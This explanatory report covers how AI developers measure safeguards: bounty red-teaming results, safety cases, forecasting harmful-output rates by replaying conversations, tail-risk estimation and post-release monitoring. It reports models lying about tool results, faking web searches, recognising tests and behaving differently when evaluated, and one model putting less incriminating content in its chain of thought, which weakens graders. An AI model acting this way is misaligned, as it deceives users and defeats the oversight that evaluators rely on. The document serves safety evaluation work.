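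These calculations also assume that queries are independent. One skilled person may send thousands of queries and find several related weaknesses, so the real uncertainty is larger. The campaigns also differed. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers the old questions and their rubrics for practice, and paid more for attacks that answered every question and less for partial ones. The practice material should have helped red-teamers find more vulnerabilities, while the lower rewards for partial attacks may have led them to find fewer.

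Effort in hours is harder to compare. Cunningham and colleagues give a total only for the final system, about 1,736 hours, which they estimated from logs. For the others, they report how long red-teamers said it took to find the successful attacks, which leaves out everyone who tried and gave up. The four attacks that got the original system to answer every question took 27 hours on average, and the one on the exchange classifier took 100. The cascade's five vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours to find. The final system's only vulnerability took 30 hours by the same measure.

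Nobody answered all eight questions on the final system in those 1,736 hours. If such successes occur at random, the true rate could still be as high as one per 580 hours of work, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. One person working full-time would need over three months to put in 580 hours, but ten people could do it in a week and a half.

Even this limit applies only to attackers like the people who took part. A failed attempt shows that someone with a certain amount of skill, time and equipment didn't find a way through. Even if thousands of people each give up after an hour, we learn almost nothing about an expert who would need fifty. For example, nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got the cascade to answer all eight questions, despite 569,000 queries. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme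 did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### From a requirement to a decision

Governments can supply some of the expertise that a bounty programme lacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) has experts from many fields try to break models' safeguards. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute argues that state evaluators can also draw on national security expertise. For instance, they may know which steps in making a weapon are hardest for an amateur, and so which answers would do the most damage. Cunningham and colleagues thank the institute, its American counterpart and FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of their system. Bowen and colleagues found that outside testers mostly tested models with the mitigations in place, possibly because companies hadn't given them any other version.

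Developers can't judge whether a result such as one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is good enough for release until they have decided what the safeguards must achieve. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore starts with a written requirement. For example, if a usage policy forbids users to carry out cyberattacks with the model, the requirement is that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. It should also specify which attackers the developer has in mind and what the developer assumes about them.

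Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. Some stop people with access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it, some keep certain people from getting access, and some maintain the other safeguards over time. The developer then gathers evidence that they work, such as results from red-teaming and fixed test sets, and has outsiders either collect part of the evidence or check it. It also plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can make good results out of date. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together meet the requirement, and writes down why. The institute recommends showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version of it, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

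The justification can take the form of a safety case, which a British defence standard defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards, so the case depends on tests without mitigations. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could do serious harm and argues that the safeguards prevent it.

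*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a control case for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that the developer's assistant doesn't add more than a set amount of expected harm by helping novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each red-teamer has obtained after each hour of work. This measures how much the safeguards slow an attacker down, which is more informative than whether anyone got through.

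An "uplift model" then converts the delay into risk. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, and p(t) the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. Some attackers give up sooner than others, so the model averages p(t) over how long they are willing to continue:

expected harm per year = a × D × average of p(t)

The developer calculates the harm with the assistant and its safeguards in place, then again with no assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds. Safeguards reduce it by making the same progress take longer.

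For example, suppose novices make 50 attempts a year at a project that requires 200 answers, and they can use ten answers a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 20 days. If red-teaming shows that evading the safeguards would take another 60 days, it takes 80. If novices would persist for 20 days in 40% of attempts but for 80 days in only 5%, the number of attempts that get through all 200 answers falls from 20 a year to 2.5.

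If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the extra 60 days disappear and the number rises back towards 20. The imaginary developer therefore keeps red-teaming after release and commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month of seeing the risk approach the limit. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk took three months to pass the limit after such a jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was fast enough.

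Much of the argument depends on the red-teamers being at least as capable as the attackers and trying just as hard. Clymer and colleagues would pay red-teamers for successful attacks and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company, since a shareholder would profit from a release. They would also let red-teamers buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker might. Banning red-teamers' accounts would constantly interrupt their work, so the developer would instead add hours to their recorded time, based on how long a separate team needed to get around a ban.

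Other parts of the argument are harder to support. The test requests have to represent what attackers would ask for, and the model has to behave in tests as it does in use, which it may not do if it can recognise a test. Estimates of the numbers of attempts and the attackers' patience come from expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The approach is least suited to harms that take only a few requests or a few days, because the damage could happen well before the month ends.

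## Can the rate of harmful outputs in use be forecast before release?

Red-teaming measures how hard a determined attacker has to work to get a harmful output from a system. A developer also needs to know how often everyday use will produce a harmful reply, because that rate determines how many people a weak mitigation will affect.

Tests with difficult prompts can't supply it. For each new model, OpenAI reports results on prompts taken from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company cautions that the error rates on these prompts don't represent average production traffic. The overall rate depends on how common each kind of prompt is as well as on how the model responds to it:

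rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here w is the share of production traffic that one kind of prompt makes up, and f is the chance that the model gives a harmful reply to it. A difficult test set gives a fair estimate of f for the hardest prompts but doesn't measure w. Suppose a model fails on 10% of hard prompts and on 1 in 100,000 of all others. The test result will be 10% however common hard prompts are in production, but about 2 replies in 100,000 will be harmful if 1 prompt in 10,000 is hard, and about 11 if 1 in 1,000 is.

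There doesn't seem to be a fixed factor for converting test results into rates of harmful outputs in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's results on difficult prompts with the rates measured in ChatGPT after release. The table shows some of the paper's figures for GPT-5.4, with the ratio between the two rates added.

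| Kind of harmful reply | Unsafe replies to difficult prompts | Unsafe replies per 100,000 in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | None |

In use, sexual content was eight times as common as violence. A developer who looked only at the difficult prompts would have concluded that violence was a bigger problem than sexual content and that extremism was not a problem.

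### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed deployment simulation to estimate the rate directly. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply in an environment as close to the real product as they can make it.

Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers add anything important to their list, settle the grader's instructions for every item, and run the grader on the replies. They use the share it flags directly as the forecast. If the company releases the model, they run the same grader on production traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

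Suppose a user sent GPT-5.2 six messages about a failing business, and the simulation picks the fourth. GPT-5.4 receives the first four messages and GPT-5.2's first three replies, then writes its own fourth reply. The simulation stops there, so it can't show how the user would have reacted to the new reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

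Hard and easy prompts turn up in their natural proportions, which is the big advantage over a hand-picked test. The researchers don't need to know w for any kind of prompt, or even think of the kind in advance. They can cover more situations by using more computing.

### How the forecasts were made and checked

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine were misalignment, such as inventing a tool's results.

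The forecasts used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, with identifying details removed first. The data excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files. The forecasts may therefore not apply to someone who chooses a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, or to another company's product built on the model.

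The forecast and the measured rate also both depend on the same automated grader. If it wrongly flags 2 harmless replies in 100,000, both will be too high by about 2 per 100,000, and comparing them won't reveal the error. For self-harm, which the grader flagged in only 3.7 replies per 100,000, that error would account for more than half of the measured rate. The study therefore tests how well the grader's results can be forecast, and those results match the true rate only if the grader is very accurate.

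The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), simply calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered, but the main results test forecasts made after release, though before the researchers had seen the outcomes.

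### Rises and falls

The simplest use of a forecast is to warn that a problem is about to get worse. Williams and colleagues compared simulation with the difficult prompts on nine kinds of harmful content over three releases, giving 27 changes in rate. In 13 of these, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so for 7.

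Three of the difficult prompts' six failures were for extremism, where every model scored 0.0% and the researchers counted the tie as a wrong answer. Without extremism, the gap narrows to 9 out of 10 for simulation against 7 out of 10 for the difficult prompts, a difference that could easily be luck with so few cases. Counting the ties isn't unfair, though, because a test that can't detect any change in extremism gives poor warning of one. For the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, which is about what guessing would achieve.

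### How close the predicted rates were

Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 10 counts the same as going from 10 to 100. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15 or 6.7.

Those are good numbers, but a developer could do about as well without any simulation by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. In figures calculated from the paper's table for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the old model's rates, and the median error is about 1.5 for each. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any sensible forecast will correlate well with the outcome.

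The table shows a few of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, all per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

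The forecast for lying about tools predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. The forecast for calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something, was too low by a factor of 21. This behavior isn't dangerous, but an error that large would matter a great deal in a forecast for weapon instructions. The forecast was too low for eight of the 11 kinds of harmful content, and underestimating harm is a worse error for safety than overestimating it.

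To compare the methods formally, the researchers gave each forecast a penalty that is smallest when the forecast equals the measured rate. For rare events, the penalty per reply is approximately:

penalty = p − q ln p

where p is the forecast and q is the measured rate. For calculator hacking, p was 0.000017 and q was 0.000352, which gives a penalty about 0.0006 higher than the old model's rate would have received. Simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average penalty was slightly higher.

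If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least as favourable to simulation 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The study therefore doesn't show that simulation beats the old model's rate overall. A few common kinds of misbehaviour dominate the average, so the result doesn't show that the methods are equally good either. Without calculator hacking, the two would have performed nearly equally well.

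The result also changed as the study went on. The table gives the p-values for the claim that simulation is better, at three stages.

| Stage | Against the old model's rate | Against the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Updated forecasts, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Updated forecasts, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found that they had converted the difficult prompts' results into rates incorrectly and had typed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes had made simulation look more accurate than it was. Williams and colleagues disclose this and say that the final 0.047 shouldn't count as confirmation. The only forecasts they made before release don't clearly beat either alternative.

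They put more weight on the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For eight of them, simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did. But this comparison favours simulation, because it includes only cases where the old rate was wrong by at least that factor. Among the nine that changed less, where the old rate couldn't be far off, simulation was closer for only three. A developer also doesn't know before release which group a problem belongs to.

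Still, I don't think the old rate is a real substitute. It always predicts no change, so it can never warn of a rise, and it gives no information about problems that no earlier model had, such as calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues ran their audit on a simulation of that release and found that it would have revealed the behaviour beforehand. But this is a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about, so we can infer little from it about how many new problems an audit would miss.

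### Replay errors and changed traffic

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product closely enough, or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations from after the release:

forecast ÷ actual = (forecast ÷ own replay) × (own replay ÷ actual)

"Own replay" is the rate of misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 answers its own users' messages again in the simulation. The forecast uses the same model and simulated environment, so it differs from the own replay only in whose conversations it starts from. The actual rate comes from the same model and users as the own replay, so the difference between those two rates comes from the environment.

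For example, suppose the forecast is 15 per 100,000, a replay of the model's own conversations gives 10, and the actual rate is 30. The environment makes the result too low by a factor of 3, and the older conversations make it too high by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.

The environment caused most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main fault was generating the simulated replies with different software from what runs ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, the main fault was in something a company can control, unlike what its users type. They don't give new ChatGPT forecasts to show how much the fix helped.

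The small error from changed traffic may also be specific to these releases. People probably used GPT-5.4 much as they had used GPT-5.2, but they might send very different requests to a model that could manage their bank account, for example. The researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after such a change. Rates also drift while a single model is in use, so the researchers now think replaying only the most recent conversations may be better.

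### Evaluation awareness

A forecast will be too low if the model behaves better during the test than after release. It may do so if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured this ability in three ways, using GPT-5.2 to produce the replies and, in separate runs, to judge them.

They first showed the judge a whole conversation and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Finally, they looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the reply.

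| Source of the conversations | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

Tests for scheming check whether a model secretly works against the people in charge of it, and tests for reward hacking check whether it cheats to get credit for a task. The judge labelled nearly every conventional test as a test, but it labelled simulated conversations as tests no more often than real ones. It mistook 5% of real conversations for tests, mostly ones where people were trying out what the model could do or asking for help with homework.

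The near-perfect scores for conventional tests are less alarming than they seem, because the judge relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". A model that recognises a test also won't necessarily cheat on it. The figures for reasoning are more worrying because the model thought about tests without being prompted to. Automated monitors also judged that these thoughts influenced its decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations.

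This evidence has a gap, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations, whereas in a real forecast the new model is given an older model's replies. A capable model might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. It isn't known whether this happens often enough to matter.

The problem is becoming more urgent for conventional tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found higher evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

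Simulation doesn't avoid all of these problems, because its graders read the chain of thought to detect misalignment. They count a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the claim isn't true. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If that trend continues, the forecast rate of fabrication could fall without models becoming more honest.

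### Simulating the tools an agent uses

Replaying a chat requires little more than its text. It is much harder to replay the work of an agent that edits files and sends requests over the internet, because the files and websites have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk causing the damage the developer wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools. When the new model issues a command, the simulator writes a response that the real tool might have given. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 redid the final part of tasks that GPT-5.4 had carried out.

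The simulator did badly without help, so the researchers gave it several sources of information. It could look up what the tools had returned in the original task and repeat the response if the new model issued the same command. It could also actually run some commands on a copy of the code as it stood at the time. It had a database of past commands and responses as examples of typical output, and read-only connections to check what a network service would return.

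To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same work and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all the extra help. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart, though a better judge might still spot the difference. More usefully, when GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks with simulated tools, its misalignment rates were close to those in the real work.

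OpenAI has since used the method to compare models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A comparison like this is probably more reliable than a forecast of the rate, because faults in the simulated tools are likely to affect both models, though not necessarily equally.

### WildChat as a public substitute

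Only the developer has its users' recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could make similar forecasts from public data. They repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to let others publish their conversations.

The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent production data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but not good enough to choose between two similar models. Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

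Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and called the results surprisingly accurate. In their analysis, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could therefore be from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. That is accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, but not to plan how many reviewers to hire.

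WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in use, even though the old conversations contained no calculator hacking. But its errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents as for the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

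A public collection also lets researchers test different companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may be measuring general quality more than the rare, serious failures Petri was built to find. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, although replacing it with another OpenAI model, o3, barely changed the order.

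### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Even perfect replays of real conversations can't reveal a failure that doesn't occur in the sample. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing it at least once in a simulation of 1 million is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

The developer would miss the harmful output about nine times out of ten. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, it would happen about once a day.

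Finding no failures still limits how common they can plausibly be, as it did in Anthropic's red-teaming. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest plausible rate. After a million replies without a failure, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in a million. At that rate, the invented service from earlier, with 100 million messages a day, would produce about 300 harmful replies a day. To lower the limit to 1 in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million replies without a failure.

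The limit also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Estimating a rate takes more data than detecting that a problem exists. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In a sample of 200,000, a failure that rare has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and a single case gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. A failure ten times as common would appear about ten times, and chance would typically move that count up or down by about a third.

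An audit for unknown problems also needs several examples, since a single odd reply could easily go unnoticed. When Williams and colleagues checked GPT-5.4's production traffic for new misbehaviour, they assumed that their audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would occur 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new. If the assumption is right, a new problem more common than 1 in 35,000 is therefore unlikely, but the audit does not rule out rarer ones.

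### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Deployment simulation takes one reply per prompt, which reveals little about how often that prompt would produce a harmful reply. A model may refuse a dangerous request once and answer it the next time, because its replies are partly random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts that both got refusals may have very different probabilities, say 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion, and the difference helps to predict how the model will behave on many more prompts.

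Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues studied how the highest value grows as the number of prompts increases. They converted each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the worst flood in a century, the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores:

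ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

This is a straight line with negative slope a. The researchers fit it to the ten highest scores in their test set. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, they set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Under the formula, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 probability of producing a harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives 5.2 for 10,000 prompts, or a probability of about 0.6%, and 3.9 for 100,000 prompts, or about 2%. After testing only 1,000 prompts, the developer can expect that 100,000 would include one that produces a harmful output about once in every 50 tries.

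Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value in 86% of cases. In their main test, their method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

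They also calculated the chance that at least one of n prompts gets a harmful reply when a user sends each prompt once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful output can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. With 100,000 prompts that each independently have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, it is about 63%.

Most of these tests used a stand-in for harm, the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence chosen for each substance. Calculating this takes a single pass through the model, but a real reply could give the same information in many other wordings. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled many replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for telltale keywords. They correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time in 75% of cases.

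The extrapolation depends on the straight line continuing far beyond the data. The line is fitted to only ten points, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, but a popular service handles billions of messages. They also assume that the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts in use and that people don't adapt to the model's answers. A patient attacker does adapt, so the forecast could be far too low for deliberate misuse.

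### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of replies to a single prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced this number with importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations that weakens its tendency to refuse. They then sampled replies from the unsafe version and corrected for how much more likely it was to write them:

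estimated risk = average of h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 if not. P(x) is the probability that the original model would write x, and Q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose the original gives one particular harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each harmful sample then counts as 1/5,000. Out of 500 samples, about 250 will be harmful, so the average is about 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. With 500 samples from the original model, the developer would have only about a 5% chance of seeing the reply at all.

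On five small open models, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needs the exact probabilities the model assigns to words, which a developer has but an outside tester often doesn't.

Angell and colleagues also showed that testing a single reply to each request can be misleading. They sent the models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Errors by the automated judge may explain part of this rise, as with the automated attacks that make thousands of attempts.

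Rewording a request, even without trying to get around the safeguards, could change the risk of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words. To estimate the rate in real use, a developer has to combine such estimates with a realistic sample of the requests people send.

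Williams and colleagues suggest doing something similar in future versions of deployment simulation. The developer would replay more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then give each of them less weight to correct for the selection. For example, if the riskiest 1% of conversations made up half of the sample, the simulation would contain 50 times as many of them as a random sample of the same size, and each would count a fiftieth as much. This would help with rare failures in familiar situations, but not with failures that arise only when people use an ability that no earlier model had, because the conversations the developer would need to replay don't exist yet.

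## How are mitigations measured once people are using them?

A forecast made from old conversations can't show how people will react to a new mitigation. The developer can observe their reactions after release, but a change in the figures doesn't prove that the mitigation caused it. To tell whether it did, the developer needs to estimate what would have happened without it.

### Shadow deployment

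In a shadow deployment, the developer runs a new check on production traffic and records its results without acting on them, so a badly set threshold doesn't cause any refusals. Anthropic tested its probe-based classifiers this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The test measured the system's flag rate, which was 0.05%, and how often the probe would trigger the more compute-intensive classifier.

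Shadow deployment can't measure recall, because nobody knows how many harmful messages the check missed. It also can't show whether people respond to a refusal by rephrasing the question or looking for a jailbreak, because users don't see any refusals.

The method works particularly well for comparing two classifiers. Both can score the same messages, and reviewers only have to read the ones the classifiers disagree on. In an invented example, the new classifier flags 400 messages that the old one passes, and 100 of them are harmful. The old one flags 600 that the new one passes, and 40 of those are harmful. Switching to the new classifier would catch 60 more harmful messages and wrongly flag 260 fewer harmless ones. The developer can work this out without knowing how many harmful messages both classifiers missed.

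### Staged release and randomised comparison

To learn how people react to a mitigation, the developer has to switch it on. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and adds more if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a mistake, but rare problems take longer to find. If the first group sends 1 million messages a day, a failure that happens once in 10 million messages will appear about once every ten days.

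How the developer picks the first group determines whether a staged release can show cause and effect. Volunteers or paying customers may behave differently from everyone else. If the developer picks people at random, it can compare them with the others until the others get the mitigation too. The two groups are alike on average, and a news story or a model update affects both, so a difference too large to be chance is an effect of the mitigation.

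The developer should assign whole accounts to a group, because one message in a conversation affects the next. It should also count harmful outputs per person assigned, including people who leave. If a new refusal drives away users who ask about drugs, harmful outputs per message may fall even though the model's replies are no safer.

Randomisation works less well against attackers. If half of all accounts lack the new safeguard, someone who opens three accounts has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one without it. Attacks they move to that account are counted in the control group, which makes the safeguard look more effective than it is.

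A control group also leaves some people without a measure that might protect them. That is acceptable when the developer doesn't know which version is better and everyone keeps the existing protection, as in a test of two wordings for a warning. Turning off crisis-line referrals for half of all suicidal users would be wrong, because the developer has good reason to think referrals help and the possible harm is irreversible. Removing a weapons classifier from a random 10% of accounts would also be wrong, because any victims of an attack would not have agreed to take part.

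Developers can get some causal evidence about a safeguard without withholding it from anyone who would otherwise have received it. If the safeguard needs human reviewers and there aren't yet enough for everyone, developers can randomise the order in which groups receive it. They can also compare what users do after messages that score just above and just below a classifier's threshold. If the threshold is 0.50, messages that score 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly alike, but only those at 0.51 trigger the safeguard. If users' behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold, the safeguard is probably the cause, though the comparison says little about messages with much higher or lower scores.

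### Graded samples, appeals and incident reports

Even without these comparisons, a developer can grade a random sample of conversations every week to estimate the rate of harmful outputs and track how it changes. Those changes may be due to the mitigation, but they may also be due to new users, school holidays or a change to the product.

Williams and colleagues measured how much rates of misbehaviour varied while each GPT-5-series model was in use, and compared this with the change from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median variation between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile this reversed, so the largest changes came with new models. A developer who compared the week before a launch with the week after could therefore easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the new model.

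The researchers warn that OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so mitigations may have caused some of the variation, rather than changes in how users behaved. The researchers excluded weeks with less than half the usual data, but chance could still explain some of the variation in the rarest kinds of misbehaviour.

User appeals reveal false positives. If a company suspends 1,000 accounts, 100 of the owners appeal and 60 win, at least 6% of the suspensions were wrong. The company can't conclude that 60% were, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. It also can't assume that the other 900 owners deserved their suspensions, since some innocent people will leave without appealing. Reviewing a random sample of those 900 would give a much better estimate of the error rate. Appeals don't reveal missed harms, because users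 whose harmful activity wasn't blocked have nothing to appeal.

Incident reports from users, families and journalists can reveal missed harms and help explain them. OpenAI looked at cases in which its systems had failed to block content and found that a classifier had usually underestimated how severe the content was, which it couldn't have learned from a failure rate alone. The company then began adjusting its thresholds.

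The number of reports doesn't show how common harm is, because press coverage may prompt more reports and many cases never come to light. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the suicide of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT for months. Her parents found out about the conversations only months after her death, when her best friend asked to see her laptop.

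### Rare harms and an imperfect grader

A graded sample can also hide a real improvement. In a hypothetical example, an automated grader has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and a new mitigation halves the true rate of harmful replies from 0.01% to 0.005%.

| Per million replies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 100 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 45 |
| False flags | 1,000 | 1,000 |
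| Rate the grader reports | 0.109% | 0.1045% |

The reported rate is about 11 times the true rate at first, and it falls by only about 4% when the true rate halves. This is because nearly all the flags are false, and the mitigation doesn't reduce false flags.

The correction used earlier for attack success rates also applies here, with A as the reported rate, r as the recall and f as the false positive rate:

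true rate = (A − f) / (r − f)

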